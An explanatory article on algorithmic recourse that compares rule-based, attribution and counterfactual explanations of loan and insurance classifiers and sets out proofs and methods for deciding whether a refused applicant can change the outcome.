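# Actionable and unactionable explanations of machine-learning classifiers

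## Classifiers, explanations and what a person can change

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, such as "approve" or "deny", using recorded facts about the case, called features, such as an applicant's age or income. Developers fit a machine-learning classifier to past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that borrowers did or did not repay, instead of writing its criteria by hand. They then run it on new applicants. Lenders, employers and public agencies make decisions this way, and the people they turn down often want to know why. An explanation of a refusal is actionable if it names things the person can change, such as savings, and unactionable if it names only things they cannot, such as age. Many researchers hold that unactionable explanations give people little guidance on what to do next.

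### Three explanations of one refusal

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, use an applicant called Alice, who asks a bank for a mortgage. The bank's classifier takes four features (her income, credit score, education and age) and puts her in the "deny" category. To give her some numbers, suppose she earns $40,000 a year and has a credit score of 600, a credit score being a single number that sums up how reliably someone has borrowed and repaid. The bank might explain the refusal with any of these sentences:

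- Rule explanation: "The classifier denies every applicant who earns $40,000 or less and has a credit score of 620 or less."
- Feature attribution: "Your credit score accounts for 45% of the decision, your income for 30%, your age for 15% and your education for 10%."
- Counterfactual explanation: "If you had earned $50,000, the classifier would have approved you."

The rule gives conditions that Alice meets and that are enough for a refusal, so anyone else who meets them is also refused.

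The attribution scores how much each fact counted. SHAP and LIME are the common methods for producing one. LIME generates artificial applicants similar to Alice, runs the classifier on them, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses that model's weights as the scores. SHAP, which comes from game theory, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and credits each with what it adds to the prediction. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders typically list the highest-scoring features in the refusal letter.

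The counterfactual answers "what would have had to be different?"

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, compare the same three types of explanation using the example of Bob, who was refused life insurance. They see limited value for Bob in the attribution (age 35%, blood pressure 20%, smoking 10%) because it only ranks the features. The counterfactual is that Bob would get the policy if he stopped smoking. This is clear advice, but if his friend Charlie smokes and got a policy anyway, Bob will feel that the insurer treated him unfairly. The rule is that the insurer refuses everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of 140 or more. Geng and colleagues hold that Bob gets no actionable advice from this rule but does get assurance that the decision was fair.

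Bob can stop smoking, though, and probably lower his blood pressure, so unchangeable features don't explain why the rule might leave him without advice. The rule gives conditions that are enough for a refusal, but Bob can't tell from it whether escaping one of them would be enough for an approval.

Even a counterfactual may not tell a person what to do. Verma and colleagues treat it as the answer to Alice's question about what she can do differently, but *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions. In its example, a refused loan applicant wants to know why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in future. The survey rephrases her questions as "what profile would have led to the loan?" and "what actions would have led me to that profile?" A counterfactual gives only the profile, so Alice learns that $50,000 would be enough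 but not how to reach that figure.

In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish three kinds of explanation. Attributive explanations give the reasons for an outcome, contrastive ones explain why another outcome didn't occur and what would have happened if the facts had been different, and actionable ones describe what anyone can do to get a better outcome. The paper uses "actionable" in an unusual sense, for changes to the system, such as a shifted decision threshold. Most work on refused applicants holds the classifier fixed and looks for changes in the person.

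### Which features can change

Karimi and colleagues sort features into three classes. An immutable feature, such as birthplace, cannot change through any action. A mutable but non-actionable feature, such as credit score, changes when other things change, but the person cannot set it directly. Alice cannot decide to have a score of 700, but her score may rise if she pays her debts regularly. An actionable feature, such as a bank balance, is one the person can change directly.

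Many ordinary features, such as age, are hard to classify in this scheme. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, give age as an example of an immutable feature, while Verma and colleagues list it as mutable, along with income. Karimi and colleagues note that it can only increase. The disagreement is mostly about words. Nothing Alice does will alter her age, so it is immutable by the definition above, even though it rises every year. The direction of the change is what matters to her, because waiting can help an applicant whom the bank turned down for being too young but not one it turned down for being too old.

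Education also changes in only one direction, but a person can raise it through effort. Ustun and colleagues call a doctorate "conditionally immutable" because a person can earn one but not lose it. Earning a degree also takes years, so Geng and colleagues require any counterfactual that recommends a higher degree to raise the person's age by at least four years. One piece of advice that Verma and colleagues imagine for Alice is to get a new master's degree. Her bank's classifier also uses age, so two of her four features will have changed by the time she graduates, and a counterfactual that allowed only for the degree may no longer hold.

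*ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals, treats historical records as immutable, like demographic traits. Cheon and colleagues, in a list of sample constraints for lending, let a count of late payments take any whole value from 0 to 12, so it can fall to zero. Both treatments are reasonable, for different features. A late payment in 2024 stays in a person's history permanently but eventually drops out of a count covering the last twelve months. Ustun and colleagues found this problem in a set of credit card data, where some people had no way to reach approval because one feature recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with a feature that records whether the person has *recently* defaulted. The developer who picks the time window therefore decides whether a late payer has a way to reach approval.

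Authors still sort features into these classes differently. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) puts credit score among the plainly mutable features because timely repayment improves it. It treats gender and the number of housing units in the mortgaged property as immutable. An applicant cannot add units to a building but could presumably look for a different one. The paper's calculations apply a penalty weight of 100 million to any change in either immutable feature, so "immutable" is, in practice, a setting that somebody chose.

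The choice of which features count as actionable is sometimes openly moral. Ustun and colleagues include marital status among the features that developers should not consider actionable. People can marry or divorce, but a bank should not advise them to. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes early work as mainly ruling out changes that would be inappropriate for anyone, such as lowering one's age or changing one's race, and later work as considering what a particular individual can manage.

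### What the explanation is for

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which discusses European data protection law, proposes three aims for explanations. They should help the person who receives a decision understand why it came out as it did, contest it, and see what could change to get a better result in future.

A one-sentence explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it and see what would change it. "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" gives the example of a bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Being told this shows the applicant that income mattered. If the bank recorded the income wrongly, the applicant has grounds to contest the decision. If the figure is right, a challenge will probably fail, but the applicant knows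 roughly how large a pay rise would justify applying again.

The aims come apart once the explanation names something nobody can change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. They then computed, for five students, the smallest change that would bring each one's predicted grade to the average. For three of them only the exam score had to move. For the two Black students, the answer was a different exam score *and* being white. As advice this is worthless. As evidence for a complaint it is about as good as a single explanation gets, because it exposes a dependence of the prediction on race. (The reverse inference fails, as Wachter and colleagues warn: a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was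 irrelevant.)

Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a US visa to attend a conference. Similar students from other countries may well get one, so "you would have got the visa with a different birthplace" is a believable explanation, but the student cannot act on it.

The claim examined here is that explanations based on unchangeable features give people little guidance on how to change the outcome. Cheon and colleagues describe a recent version, which they call "reasons without recourse", in which a refusal letter lists features that did count but no change to those features leads to approval. They accept that such letters have other uses, such as exposing discrimination and errors in the data.

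An explanation that names a changeable feature does not guarantee useful advice, because the person may change that feature and still be refused. Cheon and colleagues count this as a failure of the same kind. An unactionable explanation also does not prove that the person has no way to change the outcome. Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may rest on correct data that the person cannot alter, even when changes to other data would have worked. They propose giving the person several different counterfactuals at once.

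### Where "recourse" comes from

In law, recourse refers to the steps that people or companies take to remedy a legal difficulty. In a January 2019 paper for a conference on fairness and accountability, Ustun and colleagues applied the word to machine learning, to describe what the person can do rather than what the explanation can do. They defined recourse, in words and mathematically, as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model. They wrote that machine learning did not formally study recourse and argued that it should. In their view, existing explanation methods were no substitute, because the method of Wachter and colleagues could recommend changing an immutable attribute, and methods of this sort could miss an actionable change even when one existed. They offered refused applicants a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision.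 In their made-up example, the person could cut five credit cards to three, cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

The meaning of "recourse" has shifted since 2019. By 2020 Verma and colleagues thought the difference between recourse and counterfactual explanation had blurred, because newer counterfactual methods also took account of what people can change. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) uses "a recourse" as a countable noun for a counterfactual that respects the limits on change, stays close to the person's present features and alters few of them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) traces the same line of work from Wachter to Ustun and beyond, and objects that recourse usually begins only after someone has fixed the target, before anyone asks how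 that outcome came to be worth pursuing. The 2019 sense, in which recourse is an ability, is more useful here because a person can lack an ability altogether, which is why a refusal letter listing only age and birthplace is worrying.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Proofs show what follows from the definitions alone, whatever data a lender holds. Computer experiments measure how often standard explanations point to a change that would reverse a refusal. Experiments with people test what recipients understand from an explanation and what they then do. Legal texts set out what a lender or agency owes the person it turns down. Scoring systems in public use provide cases in which fixed traits affect decisions about real people. Ethical arguments address whether explanations should be judged by their usefulness for action.

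## What can be proved about if-then rules

Unlike a counterfactual, which is a claim about one profile, a rule is a claim about everyone who fits it. If a rule has no exceptions, we can prove some things about what a refused applicant can and cannot achieve, whatever kind of classifier the bank uses. But the best-known programs for producing rules do not check for exceptions thoroughly enough to support such proofs.

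### How programs find a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a program of the same name that works with any classifier it can query. An anchor is a rule that the person meets and that "almost always" fixes the prediction, whatever the person's other features are. The program generates artificial cases that meet the rule and measures the rule's precision, which is the fraction of these cases for which the classifier gives the same prediction as it gave the person. The program must establish with high confidence that the precision is at least 95%. Among rules that are precise enough, it favors the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all cases that meet the rule.

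The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time from the person's own features, keeping the ten most precise candidates in each round. Computing precision exactly would take too long, so the program estimates it by sampling. It treats choosing between candidates as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, like finding the best-paying slot machine in as few pulls as possible, and concentrates its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. For data in tables, each sample holds the rule's features fixed and copies the rest of the row from a real record.

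*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a program that explains a classifier's decision about one person. LORE copies the person's data and alters the copies over ten generations, favouring those that stay similar to the original, until it has about 1,000 neighbours. Half are selected to get the same decision as the person and half to get the opposite one. LORE then fits a small decision tree (a branching series of questions about features) to the classifier's decisions on these neighbours. The rule is the path the person follows through the tree. In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000, and the rule is that applicants aged 25 or under with no job who want more than 5,000 are refused. The rule holds exactly for the tree, but it may not hold for the classifier,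 because the tree only approximates it.

A customer can challenge a lender's rule of this kind by finding someone who fits it but got the loan. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2019) presents a method called MinSetCover that is meant to prevent this. It looks for the smallest set of conditions that are all true of the refused person but not all true of anyone in the dataset whom the classifier approved. This is a version of the minimum set cover problem. A typical explanation would be that all 500 people with less than five years of credit history were predicted to default.

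Rudin and Shaposhnik call this property global consistency, although it covers only the people in the dataset. In the abstract of the journal version (2023), they likewise claim agreement with the classifier's predictions "on past data". Geng and colleagues call this weaker property data consistency. They call a rule globally consistent only if every possible combination of feature values that meets it gets the same decision. The difference matters to anyone who plans to change their feature values, because the combination they are aiming for may not be in the dataset.

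### What the person could change in a published rule

Neither Anchors nor MinSetCover checks whether a person can change the features in a rule. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on the Adult data, a set of US census records from 1994 that researchers use to train classifiers to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One of their published rules for the lower prediction is "No capital gain or loss, never married". Only people with assets can change the first condition, for example by selling shares at a profit. Anyone free to marry can change the second, but Ustun and colleagues think developers should not treat marital status as actionable.

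A longer rule from the same paper has nine conditions. It concerns a man whom the classifier narrowly places in the *higher* income group, with a probability of 57%, so it is not a refusal, but it has conditions of nearly every sort:

| Condition | Could he change it? |
|---|---|
| White, male, from the United States (country of birth, in these data) | No |
| Older than 28 and no older than 37 | Only by waiting |
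| Married, recorded as a husband | Yes, but a lender should not advise it |
| High-school graduate | Only by adding to his education |
| Blue-collar occupation, low capital loss | Yes |

Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the rule is so long because almost any change to this man's record would change the prediction.

### The duality theorem

Geng and colleagues prove that rules and counterfactuals constrain each other. Take a refused applicant and consider conditions that compare a feature with the applicant's own value. For someone with an income of 500 and four open accounts, "income of 500 or less" and "four or more accounts" are conditions of this kind. A rule *R* joins several of them with "and". Write *C*(*z*) for the classifier's decision on a case *z*. The rule is globally consistent if

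for every possible case *z*: if *z* meets *R*, then *C*(*z*) = deny.

A counterfactual is any case *z*\* with *C*(*z*\*) = approve. The theorem is that every counterfactual fails to meet at least one condition of every globally consistent rule.

Suppose, for contradiction, that *z*\* meets all the conditions of *R*. Since *R* is globally consistent, *C*(*z*\*) = deny. But *z*\* is a counterfactual, so *C*(*z*\*) = approve, and the classifier cannot give both answers for the same case. Therefore *z*\* must break at least one condition. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or what data the lender holds.

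Read in the other direction, the theorem gives a way to build rules. Each counterfactual breaks a certain set of the applicant's conditions, and a consistent rule must contain at least one condition from each of these sets. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a refused customer who is 50, with four open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. Their starting guess is that the bank denies everyone aged 50 or under with four or more accounts. A counterfactual program then looks for approved profiles that fit this guess, and finds two:

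- someone with five accounts and an income of 900, whom the rule could exclude with "income of 500 or less" or "four accounts or fewer";
- someone with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000, whom it could exclude with "income of 500 or less" or "debt of 10,000 or more".

Adding "income of 500 or less" excludes both. If a further search finds no approved profile that fits, the method stops, and the customer learns that the bank denies everyone aged 50 or under who has four or more accounts and an income of 500 or less.

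Going through counterfactuals takes far less computing than checking a rule directly. One of the datasets in the paper has 34 features, and a typical explanation uses ten of them. If every feature can take *N* values, an exhaustive search for a counterfactual that changes those ten has to try *N*<sup>10</sup> combinations. Checking a rule on the same ten features means varying the other 24, which requires *N*<sup>24</sup> combinations.

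### What a consistent rule implies for the applicant

Geng and colleagues prove the theorem in order to compute rules faster, but it also bears directly on whether a rule gives guidance.

If every condition in a globally consistent rule is about an immutable feature, the rule proves that no action will help the person for as long as the lender keeps the classifier. The person will still meet the rule after any action, so the classifier will still refuse them. Age needs some care, because a person eventually stops meeting a condition such as "25 or under" without doing anything.

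The converse is false. A person may have a fixed prediction, meaning that no available action reverses it, even though no consistent rule uses only immutable features. For example, if approval requires an income of a million dollars, most applicants cannot reach that income, but income is not an immutable feature.

A rule that mixes immutable and changeable features proves less. The person has to break at least one of the changeable conditions, since the others will stay true. This can be an odd thing to learn. Another rule that Ribeiro and colleagues publish comes from a classifier trained on people released from prison, and it predicts re-arrest for black men with one to five prior offences who are not married and whose crime was not against property. A man cannot change his race, sex or record. *If* the rule were globally consistent, he could get the better prediction only by marrying.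 (Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using this classifier for bail decisions would be unfair.)

Breaking a changeable condition may also fail to reverse the decision. The refusal rule for LORE's 22-year-old has three conditions: age 25 or under, no job, and a loan of more than 5,000. According to the rest of LORE's output, one way to get the loan is to have both a job as a clerk and a car. The rule does not mention the car, so an applicant who had only the rule might find a job, apply again and be refused again. Bob's life-insurance rule left him with the same uncertainty.

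The applicant can still use the theorem to rule out some changes. If changing a single feature would be enough for approval, every globally consistent rule must have a condition on that feature. So if a globally consistent rule has no condition on a feature, changing that feature alone will not win approval. The rule for the 50-year-old customer has no condition on debt, so she can be sure that paying off her debt alone will not get her the loan.

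### An older applicant with low savings

Cheon and colleagues give a made-up example of a lender that uses only two facts about each applicant: whether they are 60 or over, and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The lender trains its classifier on 160 past borrowers.

| 60 or over? | Savings of 60,000 or more? | Did not repay | Repaid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 10 | Deny |
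| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 | Deny |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 10 | Deny |

The classifier predicts the majority outcome in each row, so it is as accurate as any classifier can be on these data, getting about 120 of the 160 cases right. It approves only younger people with savings. Cheon and colleagues use the example to show that the most accurate classifier can leave people with no way to change their prediction. The result below comes from applying the duality theorem to their table, and they do not state it themselves.

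Consider an applicant over 60 with low savings. Two rules explain the refusal, and both are globally consistent:

- "The lender denies everyone with savings under 60,000."
- "The lender denies everyone aged 60 or over."

The savings rule looks actionable because it names one thing, which the applicant can change. But saving 60,000 only moves them from the third row of the table to the fourth, where the lender also says no. From the age rule, which names something nobody can change, the applicant learns that saving is futile. The unactionable explanation gives better guidance here because it stops the applicant from spending years on a plan that cannot work.

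A younger applicant with low savings could get the same savings rule. It is good advice for them, because saving 60,000 moves them to the one row that the lender approves. Whether a true rule helps or misleads can therefore depend on facts about the person that the rule leaves out.

An automatic method could easily choose the wrong rule for the older applicant. Both rules have one condition and no exceptions, so they tie on length and precision. The savings rule covers 80 of the 160 borrowers and the age rule covers 70. A method that breaks the tie by coverage, as Anchors does, would pick the savings rule.

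### One rule or the whole list

Seeing both rules together would not have misled the older applicant. By the theorem, anyone the lender approves must break both rules, as does the only counterfactual in the table, a younger person with savings.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove a tighter result about two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the person's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. (Their conditions fix features at exact values, while those of Geng and colleagues set upper or lower limits.) A "hitting set" for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of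 the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so a complete list of either kind determines the other. The theorem adapts a result that Reiter proved in the 1980s for diagnosing faults in systems.

The paper's running example is a classifier that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for anything long, and for short items that continue an old thread and have an unknown author. It predicts "read" for everything else. A short item by a known author that starts a new thread therefore gets "read". Either of two minimal changes would turn this into "skip": making the item long, or changing both the thread and the author. The contrastive explanations are therefore {length} and {thread, author}. Their minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}, are the abductive explanations. The paper lists only {length, thread}, which it finds by inspecting the decision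 tree. But {length, author} follows from the theorem, and it is also consistent with the tree, which predicts "read" for any short item by a known author.

For the older loan applicant, {age} and {savings} are the abductive explanations and {age, savings} is the only contrastive one. Someone with the full list of abductive explanations can work out every minimal set of features to change and cross off those that include an immutable feature. A lender that sends only one rule from the list withholds information the applicant needs to do this. But sending the full list may not be practical, because a classifier with many features can have a very large number of abductive explanations.

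### How often the rules have exceptions

These proofs apply only to rules that are globally consistent, and most of the rules tested so far are not. Geng and colleagues had each program explain thousands of predictions, then used GeCo, a program that searches for counterfactuals, to look for approved profiles that fitted each refusal rule. They found exceptions to 97.4% of MinSetCover's rules for the Adult data and to about 87.0% of the rules from Anchors. The true rates may be higher, since GeCo may have missed exceptions to the remaining rules.

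In a separate test, Geng and colleagues used artificial classifiers whose real rules they knew. When the real rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors and 1.3% of those from MinSetCover were consistent. The researchers' own programs did much better, but on a large set of Yelp reviews, 16% to 23% of the programs' rules still had exceptions because GeCo sometimes missed a counterfactual.

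For some classifiers, logic solvers can prove whether an if-then rule has exceptions. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, into logical constraints and checked Anchors rules against them. More than 99% of the rules had exceptions on two of the five datasets, and more than 80% did on two others. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports that 80.5% of the rules for the Adult dataset were incorrect, 1.6% contained a needless condition and 17.9% were correct.

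One exception in the 2019 paper involves a classifier that sorts animals into classes. Anchors explains why the classifier calls a pit viper a reptile: the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth (according to the data) and has no fins. The toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the classifier calls it an amphibian.

Ribeiro and colleagues reported very different numbers. For boosted trees on the Adult data, their rules gave the right prediction for an average of 96.2% of the test cases that met them. The two findings are compatible, because a rule can hold for nearly everyone who fits it and still have an exception. For most purposes 96% is very good. It is weaker evidence about what someone can achieve by acting, because applicants who try to get approved are looking for the exceptions, so they are not a random sample of the people who fit the rule.

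Exceptions can also make two rules conflict. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) found that Anchors produces pairs of rules that make opposite predictions for the same case, which Ribeiro and colleagues had thought unlikely. The classifier gives each case only one prediction, so at least one rule in each pair must be inconsistent.

The best defence of these programs is that some exceptions are people who could not exist. Siala and colleagues give the example of an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000, and their method lets the user exclude such combinations. Geng and colleagues freely varied the features outside the rule, so their failure rates may include such exceptions. This matters most for MinSetCover, because its rules are designed to have no exceptions in the database, so every exception in that 97.4% is a hypothetical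 person. It is hard to say how badly the rules would mislead anyone without knowing how many of these people could exist.

Even so, an applicant cannot treat a rule on immutable features as proof that nothing will help unless someone has checked that the rule also holds for possible applicants outside the database. For example, a lender's records might include no one aged 60 or over with large savings. Then "the lender denied everyone aged 60 or over" could be true of all past applicants, even if the classifier would approve an older person who had saved enough. An older applicant who believed the rule would give up on saving more, although saving enough would get them approved.

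A rule that holds only for past data may mention a feature the classifier does not use. Rudin and Shaposhnik warn that "race = black" can accurately summarise the predictions of a criminal-risk model that does not use race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. A globally consistent rule with no needless conditions mentions only features the classifier uses. If the classifier ignored race, the rule would still be consistent without the race condition, so that condition would be needless.

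### Rules for getting approved

An ordinary rule gives conditions sufficient for a refusal, but the applicant wants conditions sufficient for an approval. Several methods produce rules of the second kind, called counterfactual rules. These describe a range of successful profiles, whereas a single counterfactual describes one.

LORE gets its counterfactual rules from the same tree as the refusal rule. It takes the paths that end in the other decision and keeps those where the person fails the fewest conditions. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, who is refused because she is 25 or under, works as a clerk, and has an income of 900 or less. Four paths lead to approval. Two require her to be over 25 and to make another change, so LORE drops them. The other two each require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different job.

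Counting changes treats possible and impossible changes alike. Another example in the paper uses data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The rule predicts high risk if the defendant is 39 or under, African-American and a recidivist. The counterfactual rules are being over 40 or being Native American. Guidotti and colleagues say in a footnote that people cannot lower their age or change their race, and that one could extend the measure to account for this.

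LORE's advice also depends on how closely the tree matches the classifier. Guidotti and colleagues tested this by building, for each person, a profile that satisfied a counterfactual rule and checking whether the tree and the classifier gave it the same decision. On average, the decisions matched only 58.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the person could have done everything the rule required without changing the classifier's decision. The tree was much better at reproducing the original decisions, with a 96.2% match, so its success in explaining a refusal is poor evidence that its advice is right.

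*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) describes AReS, an earlier method by Rawal and Lakkaraju that divides people into subgroups and gives each one an if-then rule for reaching the better outcome. AReS balances the rules' accuracy against how hard the changes are to make and how many people the rules cover. The paper criticises it for being slow and for cutting numerical features into arbitrary bands.

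The T-CREx method fits one or more decision trees to the classifier's outputs and picks out regions where a large enough share of realistic cases, such as 90% or 99%, gets the wanted result. Each region is a counterfactual rule. The method then adds "metarules", which specify the people for whom each counterfactual rule is best. The best rule requires changing the fewest features, and ties go to the rule that more realistic cases satisfy. Unlike a bare list of changes, a T-CREx explanation also includes what has to stay the same.

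In the Adult data, for example, an unmarried 45-year-old with no degree who works 35 hours a week would probably get the high-income prediction if they married and earned at least a bachelor's degree, provided they were still between 40 and 51 and worked no more than 40 hours. At 55, they would need to make the same two changes and work at least 41 hours. If the degree takes four years, someone who starts at 48 will finish at 52, above the first rule's age limit.

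T-CREx has no way to exclude changes that people cannot make, and Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that it may recommend getting younger. In their diabetes example, the best rule for a "no diabetes" prediction for 12 of the 23 people is a glucose level of 139.5 or less and an age of 30 or under. Five of the 12 are young enough and need only lower their glucose. Six already have low enough glucose but are over 30, so they could meet the rule only by getting younger. Bewley and colleagues believe they could make T-CREx exclude such changes without major alterations to the method.

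## What can be proved about recourse

Ustun and colleagues start from what people can change, which T-CREx leaves out. They list every change a refused applicant could make, then look for the easiest one that leads to approval. If no change works, their method proves it, even when the obstacle is an impossibly high income requirement rather than an immutable feature.

### The cheapest action that works

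Let *x* be the list of an applicant's feature values. An action *a* is a list of changes to those values. Someone who cuts five credit cards to three and a debt of $3,250 to $1,000 takes the action (−2, −2,250) and ends up with the values *x* + *a*. As before, *C* is the classifier. The problem is to

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *C*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* in *A*(*x*).

The action set *A*(*x*) contains all the changes that this person could make. It depends on *x* because people start with different features. For example, earning a doctorate is an option only for someone who doesn't have one.

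The cost function assigns each action a number, which is zero for doing nothing and never decreases as a change gets larger. Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles of the population, so that a change in dollars can be compared with a change in the number of credit cards. To audit a classifier, they set the cost of an action to the largest percentile shift in any one feature. If the lowest-cost successful action has a cost of 0.25, the applicant cannot get approved without moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. For lists of suggestions, they prefer a cost that rises more steeply at high percentiles, because going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is harder than going from the 50th to the 55th.

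The method covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add up the results and a constant, and approve anyone whose total (their score) is zero or more. Ustun and colleagues turn the search into an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here those unknowns are on-off switches, one for each permitted change to each actionable feature. "No change" is one of the permitted changes, and exactly one switch per feature must be on. If Alice's score is −3, the selected changes must together add at least 3 points.

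Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, set out the main types of constraint on an action set. With *x* and *a* now standing for the value of one feature and the change in it, they include:

| Type | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The number of dependants should not change | *a* = 0 |
| One-way change | A first-time applicant can become a repeat applicant, but not the reverse | *a* ≥ 0 |
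| Whole numbers | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts | *x* + *a* is one of 0, 1, …, 10 |
| One-hot categories | "Married" and "single" are separate yes-or-no features, and exactly one is true | The two new values are each 0 or 1 and add up to 1 |
| Logical implication | Someone without a job works no hours | New weekly hours ≤ 168 × new value of "employed" |

The first three constraints concern one feature at a time, so the integer programme can enforce them through its lists of allowed changes. The lists omit decreases for a feature that can only increase and fractions for a whole-number feature, and an immutable feature gets no switches. One-hot categories and logical implications link several features, so they need extra equations. For example, if a single person marries, the same action has to change both "single" and "married", because changing only one would record the person as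 both or neither.

A solver for integer programmes either finds the easiest successful action or proves that the programme is infeasible, meaning that no combination of permitted changes meets all the conditions and the person has no recourse. When the constraints treat each feature separately, anyone can check this by hand by choosing the permitted change in each feature that adds the most to the score. If the score is still below zero after all these changes are made together, the person has no recourse, because no other action can raise the score further.

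The same reasoning shows why a list of values can replace a continuous range of incomes. The most helpful change always lies at one end of the range, so Ustun and colleagues can prove that the verdict on recourse stays the same as long as the list includes both ends. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person. An ordinary search for counterfactuals that finds nothing does not prove that a person has no recourse.

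### One feature can open the door or close it

Ustun and colleagues also prove some results that need no solver. If a classifier approves some people and every feature is freely actionable, everyone has recourse, because a refused applicant can copy the profile of someone the classifier approves. This argument works for any classifier, linear or not.

With a linear classifier, a person has recourse if at least one feature has a non-zero weight and the person can raise or lower it without limit. Suppose an applicant's score is −3, the threshold for approval is zero, and each extra $1,000 of savings adds 0.1 points. The applicant would need to save another $30,000. If each $1,000 added only 0.001 points, they would need another $3 million. By the theorem, the applicant has recourse in both cases.

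When features have limits, one immutable feature can leave a whole group without recourse. For example, a lender might use three actionable yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a savings account, a guarantor and a steady job. Each "yes" adds one point. The lender subtracts two points if the applicant has *ever* defaulted on a loan, and it approves anyone with at least three points.

| How many of the three the applicant has | Never defaulted | Has defaulted |
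|---|---|---|
| None | 0, deny | −2, deny |
| One | 1, deny | −1, deny |
| Two | 2, deny | 0, deny |
| All three | 3, approve | 1, deny |

Everyone in the middle column can get approved by collecting the missing items, but nobody in the right-hand column can, because their best possible score is 1. The lower the threshold, the larger the penalty needed to rule out approval. If the lender required only two points, a past defaulter with all three items would be approved under a penalty of one but not under a penalty of two.

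Such a classifier can still predict well. Ustun and colleagues describe data in which each of several yes-or-no features raises the chance of a good outcome by a similar amount. If the chance exceeds 50% only for people who have all the features, and one of the features is immutable, the most accurate classifier possible will refuse everyone who lacks that feature. Dropping it would restore recourse, but could also reduce accuracy or make the classifier easier to manipulate.

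The two results give opposite answers largely because they make different assumptions about limits. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) proves matching results for in-context learning, in which a pre-trained model classifies a new case from labelled examples supplied alongside it. The paper warns against limits loose enough to allow unrealistic jumps in income or tight enough to make recourse look impossible when it isn't. Ustun and colleagues lean towards loose limits. Under such limits, a classifier may seem to offer recourse when the changes required are drastic, but an auditor will see this in the cost of recourse.

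### Reachable sets and fixed predictions

An integer programme for a linear classifier is small. For a neural network or a large collection of decision trees it can be too big to solve, since it has to describe the whole classifier as well as the constraints. Kothari and colleagues get round this by separating the two. They first list every profile that the person could end up with, which is the reachable set:

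*R*(*x*) = all profiles *x* + *a* with *a* in *A*(*x*).

An auditor then runs the classifier on each profile in the list. If it refuses them all, the person has a fixed prediction. The auditor can reuse the list to test any number of classifiers, of any type.

The paper illustrates this with a lender that asks whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both answers can change only from no to yes. The lender has 150 past borrowers:

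| Applied before? | 60 or over? | Did not repay | Repaid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Deny |

The most accurate classifier refuses only the last group. Repeat applicants aged 60 or over cannot reach any other profile, so predictions are fixed for all 42 of them, including the 15 who repaid.

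To build a reachable set, a solver finds the smallest action that the constraints allow, records the result, forbids that action and repeats the search until no allowed actions remain. The list of results grows very quickly with the number of features. Kothari and colleagues therefore split the features into groups with no constraints between them, list the options within each group and combine them. If the list is still too long to finish, a partial one can prove that a person has recourse but not that they lack it.

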